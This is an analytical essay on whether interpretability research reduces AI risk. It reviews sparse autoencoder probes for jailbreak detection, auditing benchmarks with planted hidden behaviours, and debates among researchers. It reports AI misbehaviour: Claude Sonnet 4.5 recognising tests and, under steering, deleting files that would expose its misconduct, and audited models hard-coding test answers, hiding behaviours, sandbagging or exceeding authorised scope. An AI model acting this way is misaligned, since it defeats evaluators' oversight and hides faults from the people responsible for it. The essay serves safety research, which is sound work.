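Another belief seems to matter at least as much, but appears only in an appendix of replies to objections. The team expects the first truly dangerous systems to be fairly similar to current language models, at least if they arrive soon. If they aren't, we would learn little about the North Stars from success on most of the team's proxy tasks. The team replies that anyone who expects very different systems should be less excited about nearly all empirical safety work. That's true, but the assumption isn't more likely to hold because many others share it, and it belongs in the main list.

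### Sparse autoencoders and the wrong measure of success

The team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, hoping they would lead to an interpretable representation of any activity inside a model, which would make many other kinds of interpretability research far easier. In a progress update that April, the team gave its two main goals as scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models and doing more basic science on them. Both goals were about improving the tool, and neither described a task that somebody could do once the tool was better.

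The team judged its progress mainly by two numbers. *Sparsity* is how few features an autoencoder uses to describe a model's activity, and *reconstruction error* is how much is lost when it rebuilds the activity from those features. The two trade off, because an autoencoder that can use more features can usually rebuild the activity more accurately. Researchers counted a new design as an improvement if it had a lower reconstruction error at the same sparsity.

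They found several such designs and showed that the method still worked on frontier models, but nobody could say what the better scores meant. Perfect reconstruction would have been a remarkable result, but the team thought it unrealistic. The team had no way to tell how small an error was small enough, or what an autoencoder with a given error could be used for, so the chain had no sufficiency threshold. There was also no list of a model's true features to compare the learned ones with. The team later felt that six months of this work had taught it little about whether its original hope was sound.

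Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, reported a different test in 2025. They reasoned that if sparse autoencoders would eventually help with ambitious goals, the tools should already make possible something that was hard without them. They looked for a task that other people cared about, and that they could measure objectively and describe without mentioning interpretability. They also wanted a task on which sparse autoencoders might have an advantage, so that a failure would be informative.

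They chose to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards. Using the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, they trained probes on 4,046 examples, then tested them on 1,014 similar examples and 3,850 from different datasets with different disguises. Some examples only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat an alarming sentence in capital letters.

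An ordinary linear probe can use all of the model's activity at the chosen layer, while a *sparse probe* can use only one or a few of the features that the autoencoder has found. The researchers expected the ordinary probe to do at least as well on familiar examples. They predicted that sparse probes might do better on unfamiliar ones, because a probe with only a few meaningful features to choose from should have less opportunity to learn *spurious correlations*. These are patterns that go with harmful requests in the training data but not elsewhere, so they are not real signs of harmful intent.

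The prediction failed. The ordinary probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the familiar examples and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. Probes that used a single feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes that used about 20 features could, and did well on the familiar examples but clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

The researchers also trained an ordinary probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activity, to measure how much relevant information was lost. Performance fell by only 0.0018 on familiar examples but by 0.048, more than 25 times as much, on unfamiliar ones. Testing only on familiar examples could therefore hide how much relevant information an autoencoder loses on new data.

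The team published its prediction together with the result, so outsiders can't verify that the prediction came first. The team had little reason to invent one, though, since the failure reflected badly on its own work from the previous year. A team that wants others to rely on such a test can publish a dated prediction before running the experiment.

### What a failed prediction can and can't refute

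Smith and colleagues found it unexpectedly hard to decide what to conclude. "Harmful intent" might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case sparse probes would have no advantage even with a perfect autoencoder. If it is such a combination, the autoencoder might have missed some of the right features or failed to learn them cleanly. The dictionary might also contain features for both spurious patterns and real signs of harm, in which case restricting a probe to a few features would not steer it toward the real signs.

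Unclean or missing features are a reason to build better autoencoders, while a concept that doesn't break down into a few parts suggests a more basic problem with the approach. The experiment couldn't show which explanation was right. It tested the hope together with a bridging assumption, that good features would make a probe more robust, and the researchers ended up less confident of that assumption too. If they had written the assumption down as a separate link, they might have looked for a way to test it first, perhaps in a small artificial model whose true features they already knew.

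The comparison was also slightly unfair to the sparse autoencoders, because they exposed a flaw in the data, and fixing it presumably helped the ordinary probe as well. Early on, the researchers noticed that one of the best autoencoder features for separating harmful from harmless examples responded to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could do well using punctuation alone. The researchers corrected this and other accidental differences before the final comparison. Finding the flaw was the project's one positive result for sparse autoencoders, and the researchers doubt they would have noticed it with linear probes alone, unless they had read through the data.

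Even that advantage may not be unique. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) report in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could match autoencoders at finding spurious correlations and poor-quality data. They also tested sparse probes under difficult conditions. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes the results as substantially more negative than the ones they had posted a few months before, and warns that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about. The two groups aren't fully independent, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both studies.

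Some results favored autoencoders. The DeepMind team cites a study in which they seemed to make better classifiers of personal information, though they did worse on English-only data. Autoencoders have also helped researchers find things they weren't looking for, such as a model's internal signal for whether it can recall facts about a named person. The team now sees autoencoders as a tool for discovery, and thinks that someone who already knows what to look for should usually collect examples of it and train a probe.

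The harmful-intent experiment alone wouldn't have changed the team's plans. But other groups had found similar results for other uses, including attempts to remove knowledge from models, and there were few convincing successes. The researchers argued that if sparse autoencoders were a major advance, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks on which they beat simpler methods. They made the work a lower priority without calling it useless. The team could hardly have reached that decision from reconstruction scores, which had been improving all along.

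### When Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised the tests

Developers who test a model before release assume that good behaviour in the tests predicts good behaviour in use. In 2025, Anthropic found evidence that this link was weaker than it looked.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report on the model, describes 100 staged scenarios in which the model could serve its own interests by doing something wrong. Its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, had misbehaved in about 11 percent of them and Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none, but the newer model remarked in more than 80 percent of cases that the situation looked like a test. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that two outside evaluators, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, also found the model better than earlier ones at recognising its situation, and that it seemed to behave better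 as a result.

Anthropic's researchers then identified 14 patterns in the model's internal activity that seemed related to recognising tests, and reran the scenarios with each one weakened in turn. The model mentioned less often that it was being tested, and when some of the patterns were weakened, it began to misbehave in at most 8 to 9 percent of scenarios. In one scenario, it deleted files that would have exposed its own misconduct.

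The DeepMind team concludes from this that the tests "weren't measuring alignment; they were measuring evaluation awareness". The system card supports a weaker claim. The highest rate for any pattern was 8 to 9 percent, and most patterns produced a rate of 1 to 5 percent or zero. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4.5 pointed out every time that it was being tested. Weakening the patterns in these scenarios raised its misbehaviour from zero to a few percent, compared with over 40 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. In scenarios about financial crime, the rate stayed at zero. Anthropic concluded that the good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests, but that the model had also genuinely improved.

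The intervention might have caused the misbehaviour in some other way, so the researchers also disturbed ten randomly chosen features with the same strength. The model never misbehaved, so a disturbance alone wasn't enough to cause it. They couldn't entirely rule out that their patterns mixed recognition of tests with ethical behaviour, although nothing about how they chose the patterns suggested this. The intervention may also have made the model reason less well. The model deleted the files without discussing whether it should, which is unusual for this model when it misbehaves without intervention.

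The failed assumption was that a model behaves the same in a test as it would anywhere else. Evaluators could leave this unwritten for a long time because they had little reason to doubt it with earlier models. Researchers had discussed for years whether models might behave differently in tests, but the DeepMind team says that they had observed only minor examples before 2025. Anyone who had written the assumption down could also have listed a warning sign, such as the model starting to mention the test.

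The DeepMind team says that the ability to evaluate a frontier model broke and that interpretability researchers were able to fix it. The researchers did find the fault and roughly estimate its size, but Anthropic doesn't treat the problem as solved. It writes that even a perfect understanding of how a model behaves in contrived tests probably wouldn't be enough, and that evaluators also need to see how it acts in realistic situations. In 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal activity appears largely to distinguish tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour had so far been modest.

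### Concreteness and validation

These cases also show why it helps to ask separately whether anyone has said exactly what to do with a result and whether anyone has shown that doing it works. Orgad and colleagues call the corresponding criteria *concreteness* and *validation*. Concreteness ranges from papers that suggest nothing, or only that their findings "could inform safety research", to papers that specify an action in enough detail for someone else to carry it out. Validation ranges from untested proposals to systematic evidence that the action has useful effects outside interpretability research.

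The DeepMind team's work on reconstruction scores was low on both criteria, at least as a route to safer models. Orgad and colleagues rate Anthropic's examination of Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other examples, highly on both, since the researchers specified an intervention and measured what it changed.

The harmful-intent experiment is harder to place on a scale that runs from "untested" to "shown to work", because the researchers tested a concrete proposal thoroughly and it failed. A written theory of impact should record failed links separately from untested ones, so that readers can see which links need an experiment and which need a different argument.

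Orgad and colleagues also object to comparing interpretability methods only with one another, which they call "grading on a curve". They want researchers to compare these methods with ordinary ones, such as prompts and further training, and to check that an intervention doesn't change unrelated behaviour. They count something as an action only if people wouldn't have taken it without the insight, which is a demanding condition. If a company would have delayed a release anyway because of its behavioural tests, an interpretability finding that also supported a delay didn't cause it.

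Scoring well on both criteria doesn't establish a theory of impact. The framework deliberately includes improvements in performance as well as safety. One of its successes is a study that identified which demonstrations were harming a robot's training and got leading results with a third of the original data. The action is concrete and the evidence is good, but the study has no bearing on catastrophic risk. The criteria apply to the links between a result and a decision, so an author still has to argue that the decision would make a catastrophe less likely.

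### When the proxy drifts from the goal

An obvious objection to this approach is that a proxy task adds another unproved link. A team that replaces "we will understand models" with "we will pass this task" has a measurable target, but it must still assume that passing the task brings it closer to the goal. By Goodhart's law, that assumption becomes less reliable as the team puts more effort into passing.

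The DeepMind team accepts the objection and says it chose the word "proxy" partly as a reminder of this problem. It gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that write something like "I should lie now". This detector could score very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but fail on a model that deceives strategically. The team advises researchers to challenge their proxies regularly by asking how someone could do well on the task without making progress on the goal, and by testing on different data. If the task stops tracking the North Star, they should change it or choose another. The team thinks the available proxies for some problems are so poor that researchers should wait for better models to study.

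This advice is sensible but hard to follow. Nobody can measure progress on the North Star directly, so researchers have no measurement to compare the proxy with. They can only collect indirect signs that the proxy has stopped tracking the North Star, and they may miss those signs unless they have decided in advance what would count.

Drift can also happen without anyone trying too hard to pass. One commenter on the post discussed a technique that gets a model to reveal secrets by writing the beginning of its answer. This works well on current models, perhaps because they don't guard against it. More capable models probably will, so a comparison run today could favour a method that will soon stop working. The commenter suggested teaching a model about the technique and repeating the comparison. One of the post's authors agreed that such artificial models are useful for testing a specific expectation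 about the future, but preferred real models when they are a good enough proxy, because a researcher exploring an artificial model may only discover its quirks.

Researchers can limit the damage by not optimising the number they care about most. According to the DeepMind team, the sensible target in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 work was to suppress the model's recognition of tests. Searching for the intervention that produced the most misbehaviour would have favoured one that simply made the model worse. In practice, the target wasn't completely separate from the measure of misbehaviour. Anthropic's researchers adjusted the strength of their interventions by trial and error, aiming for the largest observable effects that left the model coherent, and they say that more systematic methods would increase confidence in such experiments.

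Anthropic's staged scenarios were a proxy for how the model would behave in use, and they had become less reliable. The researchers had two clues: the score unexpectedly fell to zero, and the model kept saying it was in a test. If the model had recognised the tests without saying so, it would have got the same score, and the researchers would have had only the first clue, which is easy to mistake for good news.

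## Comparing the written theories with later results

The 2022 longlist and the 2023 critique are now old enough to check against what happened. Both made claims about what interpretability would or wouldn't do, but neither gave dates or specified which results would show those claims to be right or wrong, so anyone checking them has to decide what counts as having been right.

### How Segerie graded his own critique

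Segerie did this for his own post, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, around the end of 2024, when LessWrong, the forum where he had published it, reviewed its posts from the previous year. He marked the post's claims on a five-point scale according to how confident he was that he had been right: more than 90 percent, 70 to 90, 30 to 70, 10 to 30, or less than 10 percent.

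He gave the top mark to his claim that interpretability is a poor predictor of future systems, because he still knew of no case where it had predicted them reliably.

He left two of his main claims open. He had written that auditing a model for deception with interpretability was out of reach, and now found this slightly too strong. He suggested saying instead that auditing deception *without* interpretability was much simpler, since the first major audits had relied on prompting models and studying their behaviour. He was also unsure about enumerative safety. Friends had tried something like sparse autoencoders before he wrote the post, apparently without success, so he was surprised by how well they later worked. But he still expected that an autoencoder trained on a sleeper agent, using only prompts without the cue, would show no feature for deception.

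The lowest mark went to his warning that useful interpretability would be too dangerous to publish because other people would use it to build stronger systems. He now thought that even a successful autoencoder probably wouldn't improve a model's abilities much, and that interpretability seemed better at removing abilities than at adding them.

Segerie was grading himself, and he had a stake in the outcome because he had since co-founded the French Center for AI Safety to pursue the kind of work he had recommended over interpretability. The points he conceded are therefore more informative than the ones he marked as correct. Some of those he marked as correct were recommendations, such as steering the world towards transparency, which no event could prove true or false. His percentages reflect how he felt in hindsight, so we can't use them to judge whether he was well calibrated in 2023.

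One of the marks shows how the wording of a claim can make it hard to assess. Segerie had written that whatever you want to do with interpretability, you can probably do better without it. He marked this as open, even though he couldn't name a single mechanistic technique that beat ordinary methods at a practical goal outside toy models. The claim covered both the present, which he was sure about, and the future, which he wasn't. If he had written a separate claim for each, he could have marked the one about the present as correct and left the other open.

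The table applies the same exercise to six entries from *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*.

| Theory | Assumption in 2022 | Objection in 2023 | Evidence by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing | Developers can check a trained model and release it only if they are confident in it | Auditors already do this by talking to the model | Investigators found many planted faults, most often by prompting |
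| Auditing for deception | This is much easier than a full audit | The tools are far from the level required | Detectors lost most of their accuracy on models trained to lie, and nobody had a confirmed natural case to test them on |
| Better prediction of future systems | Understanding models will give something like laws of how they change with scale | Interpretability explains things only after other methods have found them | Segerie knew of no reliable prediction when he reviewed his post |
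| Microscope AI | People can learn what a system knows without deploying it | People learn from what programs do, not from their internals | Four chess grandmasters improved after studying positions that researchers had found through AlphaZero's internals |
| Norm setting | Companies will come to expect one another to interpret a system before release | Tests of behaviour are a more direct basis for a norm | Anthropic examined the internals of some of its models before releasing them |
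| Enabling regulation | Rules will work better if tools can check compliance | The same as for norm setting | In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive thought it too early to require such checks |

### What the auditing experiments found

Anthropic's hidden-objective exercise of 2025 was an early trial of the "Auditing" entry. Three of the four teams found the planted objective, which was to exploit flaws in how the model's answers were scored. Amodei wrote that some of the successful teams used interpretability tools productively. But these teams could also search the training data, so their success doesn't show that they needed those tools.

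Four teams and one model are also too few to compare methods, and nobody can repeat the exercise with the same people once they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the people with an AI agent and the single model with 56. The researchers planted one of 14 behaviours in each model, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained the model not to confess. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model at length, then made ten guesses about its behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on every model with every set of tools.

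The agent succeeded 35.5 percent of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The three tools that helped most didn't look inside the model. In one, the model continued a piece of raw text instead of answering a question, and success rose to 58.0 percent. Having the model write the user's next message gave 53.2 percent, and dictating the first words of its answer gave 51.6 percent. All three tools relied on a second AI model to supply many varied prompts, and without it they did no better than conversation.

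Interpretability tools raised the agent's success on some models and lowered it on others. Researchers had planted some of the behaviours by training on documents that described them, and others by training on conversations that demonstrated them. On models with the milder training against confession, the agent's average success rose from 40.2 to 46.9 percent with an interpretability tool if the models were document-trained, and hardly changed if they were conversation-trained. Where the training had explicitly penalised confessions, the tools lowered the agent's success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

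That last result bears on Nanda's 2022 argument that a model trained only on its outputs may not have learned to disguise its internals. The training in *AuditBench* penalized models for their outputs but never for what interpretability tools found in their internals, so those tools should have given the agent an advantage, but they didn't. This is only weak evidence against Nanda's argument, because the information may have been there but the agent couldn't use it.

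Sheshadri and colleagues found signs of this. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, a strong hint, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another tool pushed the models' internal activity towards honesty. The models then often falsely admitted to misbehaviour, and the agent followed these false leads. Its success rate with this tool was 22.3 percent, well below its rate with no tool.

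The sparse autoencoder did have one clear success, on one version of a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. Through conversation, the agent found this behaviour in only 1 of 16 runs. With the autoencoder, which showed features for AI governance and criticism of government, the agent asked about AI policy and found the behaviour in 8 runs. But with either of two prompting tools, it found the behaviour in 15.

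Segerie's preference for making models talk therefore held up fairly well in this benchmark. Two other studies suggest when it might not. *Pando* (2026) varied whether a model explained itself faithfully, misleadingly or not at all. Prompting matched or beat every interpretability method when the explanations were faithful, but some interpretability methods helped when they were missing or misleading. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an agent tried to uncover biases that researchers had planted in models answering clinical questions. Without access to the models' internals, the agent tended to do better the more often a model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning (a correlation of 0.79).

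So the direct method works best on models whose output reveals the problem. Segerie predicted in 2023 that dangerous reasoning would appear in readable text, and his case against auditing with interpretability depends on that prediction being right. Prompting can also fail on a model that hides its capabilities. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which investigators without access to the internals couldn't identify models that were underperforming on purpose.

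A commenter on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* suggested that a commercial model's words may be a worse guide to its internals than a test model's, because companies put far more work into making a product sound friendly than researchers put into a test model. Examining the internals would then be more valuable in practice than in experiments. It could also be less valuable. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training a model narrowly on one behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of it, so planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) leaves open whether gains measured on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones. That was the first assumption in the theory of impact for the sleeper-agent probe, and Segerie raised it in his review, saying he would really like to know whether the probe worked on a model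 that nobody had trained to be harmful.

### Learning chess from a model's internals

"Microscope AI" had an unusually quick test. In August 2023, Segerie argued against it by citing a study of AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. The researchers had searched the program only for concepts people already knew, and had gained no fundamental new insight. Ten weeks later, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) reported in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* that they had extracted new concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters.

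The researchers treated a concept as a direction in the program's internal activity that goes with a particular kind of plan. They kept a direction only if it carried information missing from the program's representation of human games and they could use it to teach another AI system. Then they looked for positions that showed each concept most clearly and turned them into puzzles.

Four grandmasters first tried a set of these puzzles unaided. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and afterwards tried new puzzles on the same concepts. One concept involved improving your own pieces while restricting the opponent's. In one of its puzzles, AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke a pawn advance, which weakened the squares around the black king and made a queen sacrifice work several moves later. One grandmaster had chosen a more natural bishop move. This grandmaster missed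 AlphaZero's plan in all four of the first puzzles on this concept, but found it in two of the four new ones.

All four players scored higher after the lesson, rising from 0 to 42 percent, 33 to 58, 25 to 42, and 38 to 44. Each player had only 12 or 16 puzzles at each stage, so the gains come to five, three, two and one additional puzzles. Together the four solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it. No comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's lines, and an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's preferred move. On one concept, a grandmaster solved a puzzle before the lesson but missed the right move in a new one afterwards.

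The study still contradicts the strong form of Segerie's objection, because the researchers used the program's internals to decide what to teach. In his review, he called it a very good paper, but closer to a detailed analysis of behaviour guided by the internals. That's a fair description of the lesson, in which the grandmasters saw moves but no internal activity. To find out what the internals added, someone would have to compare these puzzles with ones chosen from AlphaZero's games by a simpler method. Segerie also expected future general-purpose systems to teach us such concepts directly.

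The study doesn't settle whether the theory of impact is correct, because the theory also depends on people doing without the AI once they have learned from it. Chess players can learn from a program while people keep using it.

### Whether a failed audit stops a release

Nanda's entry on auditing said that "we" would deploy a system only if "we're confident it's safe". Taken literally, this rule requires a company to hold a model back until it has good enough evidence of safety. A company could instead release a model unless its tests find a serious fault. The two rules lead to different decisions when an audit is inconclusive, which is likely to be often.

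There is some evidence that companies follow the weaker rule. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) says that OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model hadn't reliably stayed within the scope of what it was authorised to do in internal tests. But this was two months after the Hugging Face break-in. Before the break-in, OpenAI staff had let the work continue despite a genuine alert. A chain that relies on this link should allow for the possibility that companies are more careful after an accident than before one.

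Support for the stricter rule weakened in the same year. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic dropped an earlier pledge in February 2026 to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. A pledge about development isn't quite the same as a decision about one release, but whether a worrying result leads to a pause now depends partly on the company's lead, which an audit can't change.

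The reported fault in GPT-6.1 Astra was behavioural, and testers can find faults of that kind without interpretability, by watching what a model does. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) discusses a similar, earlier case at the same company, in which a version of GPT-4o flattered users to an extreme degree. People noticed the problem in the model's behaviour, traced its causes by informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit or a set of activations responsible. Potts works on interpretability and is optimistic about it in the long run, but he wrote in August 2025 that he still had no safety success story. He said that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would rely on a massive amount of adversarial testing in the near term and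 treat interpretability as a long-term investment.

Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out soon afterwards and is a better candidate for such a story. Interpretability changed how Anthropic read its test results, although Anthropic still released the model. Hubinger had come close to predicting this use. In his 2023 comment on Segerie's post, he also suggested that good safety evaluations would probably need interpretability, a theory of impact the post hadn't addressed. He thought this could matter a lot if evaluations became the main tool for governing AI. "Need" may be too strong, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 also said openly that it thought it was being tested, which evaluators could see without interpretability.

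Whether evidence from a model's internals could stop a release by itself is less clear. Another commenter on Nanda's 2025 post, who works on AI control, doubted that anyone could use such evidence to convince other people that a model is deceptive. If the commenter is right, an auditor who finds a suspicious feature should use it to look for bad behaviour that a manager can see, and the chain for auditing needs an extra link from the internal evidence to a demonstration of that behaviour. The agent in *AuditBench* worked this way when it succeeded with the sparse autoencoder. It took the hint about regulation and kept questioning the model until the model showed its bias.

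### Amodei and Nanda in 2025

Amodei's April 2025 essay is the most ambitious restatement of the auditing theory by someone who can decide on releases. He hoped for something like a brain scan that would have a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that jailbreaks could exploit. Developers would scan a model, train it further to fix the problems and scan it again. He admitted that a gap remained between theory and practice, because even a complete list of a model's concepts and circuits wouldn't by itself show developers how to reduce the risk. The list was also far from complete. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more, in which case the company had found at most about 3 percent.

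Amodei also gave dates, which makes his theory easier to check than the 2022 list. He would bet strongly on a reliable scan within five to ten years (2030 to 2035), but he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. On the early end of both estimates, the scan comes at least three years too late. Amodei called this a race. He wanted governments to restrict chip exports to China, which he believed could give the United States a lead of one or two years, and to use part of that lead for interpretability. His theory of impact therefore depends on geopolitics as well as technical progress. It fails if the lead never appears or if companies use it to build stronger systems sooner.

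He thought it made no sense yet to legally require companies to scan their models, because nobody could say what the law should specify. He preferred requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before a release. The longlist had left open how good a tool would have to be before a regulator could rely on it, and three years later that question was still the obstacle to requiring scans.

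Nanda published *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* soon after Amodei's essay and partly in response to it. He first presented the post as a reply to the claim that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception in advanced AI. When he reread the essay, he found that it made a weaker claim, so he corrected his post and apologised.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about how much reliability is sufficient. Nanda, writing about superintelligence, suggested that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9 percent chance of stopping a catastrophe. A tool that found eight in ten problems would arguably meet Amodei's 2027 target of detecting most of them but fall far short of Nanda's standard, so both could turn out to be right.

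They differ about the scan. Nanda asked whether an auditor would have to understand 90, 99 or 99.99 percent of a model before ruling out deception. One commenter replied that existing explanations covered perhaps 20 to 50 percent of even the tiny parts they set out to explain. Nanda wasn't very confident in his own forecast. He acknowledged that the way models are trained or studied might change, and said he couldn't reason well about what large numbers of automated researchers might discover.

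For powerful systems short of superintelligence, Nanda thought interpretability was worth having but probably not his first choice, because reading a model's written reasoning looked easier. Segerie had recommended something similar in 2023, though Nanda still wanted interpretability as an extra layer. Amodei's deadline hasn't passed. The *AuditBench* results suggest that publicly available interpretability tools are far from finding most problems, but they come from a small agent working on an open model, and a company's own staff and tools may do better.

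### Which links people saw coming

People had named several weak links years before there was much evidence about them: that training against a tool could break it, that a rival might release what a careful developer held back, that simpler methods would often do as well, and that models might behave differently in tests.

Naming these links did not show how strong they were or get them tested quickly. Segerie raised the objection about simpler methods without indicating how much the answer would depend on whether a model explains itself. Nanda's warning about training against a tool is among the oldest, but in 2026 Cooney and colleagues still listed testing it as future work on lie detectors.

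Experiments revealed other weak links that neither the longlist nor the critique mentions. An investigator can have the right evidence and fail to draw the right conclusion from it. A tool can make an audit worse by leading the investigator away from a method that was working. How well a tool works can depend on whether a model learned a behaviour from descriptions or demonstrations. Google DeepMind's team had also thought that sparse probes might do better on unfamiliar examples, but its tests did not support this.

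The links that people foresaw mostly concern motives, such as a model's reason to hide or a company's reason to go ahead. You can work those out by imagining yourself in their position. The links that only experiments revealed concern what happens when someone uses a tool. Authors who can't run such an experiment can still write down who will read the tool's output and what that person is supposed to conclude from it. None of the 19 entries from 2022 did this.

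## What studies of similar exercises in other fields found

Writing a theory of impact means explaining how one thing leads to another, in the hope of noticing what you can't explain. Psychologists have measured whether this happens with simpler subjects. Rozenblit and Keil began this work in 2002 by asking people how well they understood ordinary objects, and *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants were shown examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding on a seven-point scale, then used it to rate their understanding of 48 items such as zips and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four items. Next, they answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again.

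People rated their understanding lower after explaining than before. They overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Psychologists call this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. Later studies reported it in both novice and expert adults. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, studied it in 48 children from each of three school years.

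In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) gave participants a task quite similar to writing a theory of impact, which was to state "precisely how each step causes the next step in one continuous chain". According to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, one cause of the illusion may be that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce the result. Someone who asks how a phone works with a wireless speaker usually wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. Similarly, a researcher asked how a probe would reduce risk may answer that it detects deception. That is the probe's purpose, but stating it can feel like explaining how the risk would fall.

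Researchers might be better than other people at judging their own understanding, though Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, doubts that the difference is large. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that we should take seriously the possibility that scientists have the illusion too. Both are arguments, not measurements of working scientists. Even if researchers are better judges within their own subject, a theory of impact usually takes them outside it. Someone who builds probes for a living may know no more than a layperson about how a company decides to delay a release.

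Having a language model write the chain could make the problem worse. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may feel they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI. If so, a researcher could end up with a complete document and feel more confident without having tried to explain the chain themselves.

Feedback is the biggest difference between the two tasks. Rozenblit and Keil could give participants an expert's account of a zip a few minutes after they tried to explain one, but nobody can give an interpretability researcher a similar account of how interpretability prevented a catastrophe. Without that feedback, writing a theory of impact may still expose steps the researcher can't fill in, but it won't show whether the steps they did fill in are wrong.

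### Explaining a policy or giving reasons for it

Lower self-ratings would be more useful if they also changed what people believed or did. Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013), in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, tested whether they do, using political policies. In their first experiment, 198 US residents rated how well they understood six policies, including a flat tax and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions, and then explained how two of them worked. Their average rating fell from 3.82 to 3.45 out of 7.

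Their positions also became slightly more moderate. The researchers measured extremity as the distance from the middle of the scale, from 0 to 3. Among the 87 people who stated their position both before and after explaining, average extremity fell from 1.41 to 1.28. Some of them might have felt obliged to sound more moderate after writing a poor explanation, so the other 111 stated their positions only afterwards, and their extremity averaged 1.19.

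The second experiment compared explaining how a policy works with listing reasons for supporting or opposing it. The analysis included 47 people who explained and 65 who listed reasons. People's ratings of their own understanding fell more among those who explained. Their positions also became more moderate, while the positions of those who listed reasons didn't change. In a third experiment, 92 participants could give a 20-cent bonus to an advocacy group. Among those with the strongest views, people who had explained the policy were less likely to donate than people who had listed reasons. Fernbach and colleagues think the two exercises had different effects because people can base reasons on values, hearsay and general principles, which don't require much knowledge of the policy.

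Most entries in the 2022 longlist are reasons in this sense. Someone can agree that interpretability might help regulators without knowing what a regulator would do with an interpretability tool. Writing that route as a chain requires the author to say what the regulator would do. If the second experiment's result applies here, writing the chain should reveal more gaps in the author's knowledge than adding entries to a list.

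The effect on opinions hasn't held up, though. In *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, Crawford and Ruscio (2021) repeated the second experiment twice, with 306 and 405 people, and the third once, with 343, after registering their plans in advance. Participants again reported understanding less after explaining a policy, but their positions stayed as extreme as before. FORRT, which keeps a public record of replications, lists another attempt by Walker and colleagues in 2023, in which positions were more extreme when people set out their understanding of a policy.

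There is decent evidence that explaining makes people feel less knowledgeable, but little evidence that it changes their opinions. A researcher who writes out a chain may likewise admit that two of its links are weak and carry on with the same project. That could be the right decision, since a weak link may be worth testing. But a funder who asks for theories of impact mainly to redirect research shouldn't expect the writing alone to do it. The participants gave views on national policies, which they could do little about. Researchers can change their own projects, which should make a change of mind more useful to them, but they may also have spent years on the method in question.

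### Whether explaining finds the particular gap

The usual explanation for the drop in ratings is that trying to explain something shows people which parts they don't know. If that's right, explaining a zip should make people doubt their knowledge of zips but not of snow. Meyers and colleagues tested this by having people rate their knowledge of six items, explain one and then rate all six again. In two of the three experiments, other participants copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining anything.

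The table gives the average fall in self-rated understanding, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Experiment | The item they explained | The other five items | People who explained nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 people, six mechanical devices | 0.39 | 0.54 | No such group |
| 327 people, the same devices | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 264 people, a mix of devices, natural events and economic questions | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

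People lowered their ratings of their own understanding at least as much for things they hadn't tried to explain as for the thing they had. Meyers and colleagues warn against concluding that explaining something else lowers a rating more than explaining the thing itself, because the pattern varied from item to item. But explaining how a speedometer works made people less sure that they understood zips, and in the third experiment the effect carried over between unrelated subjects.

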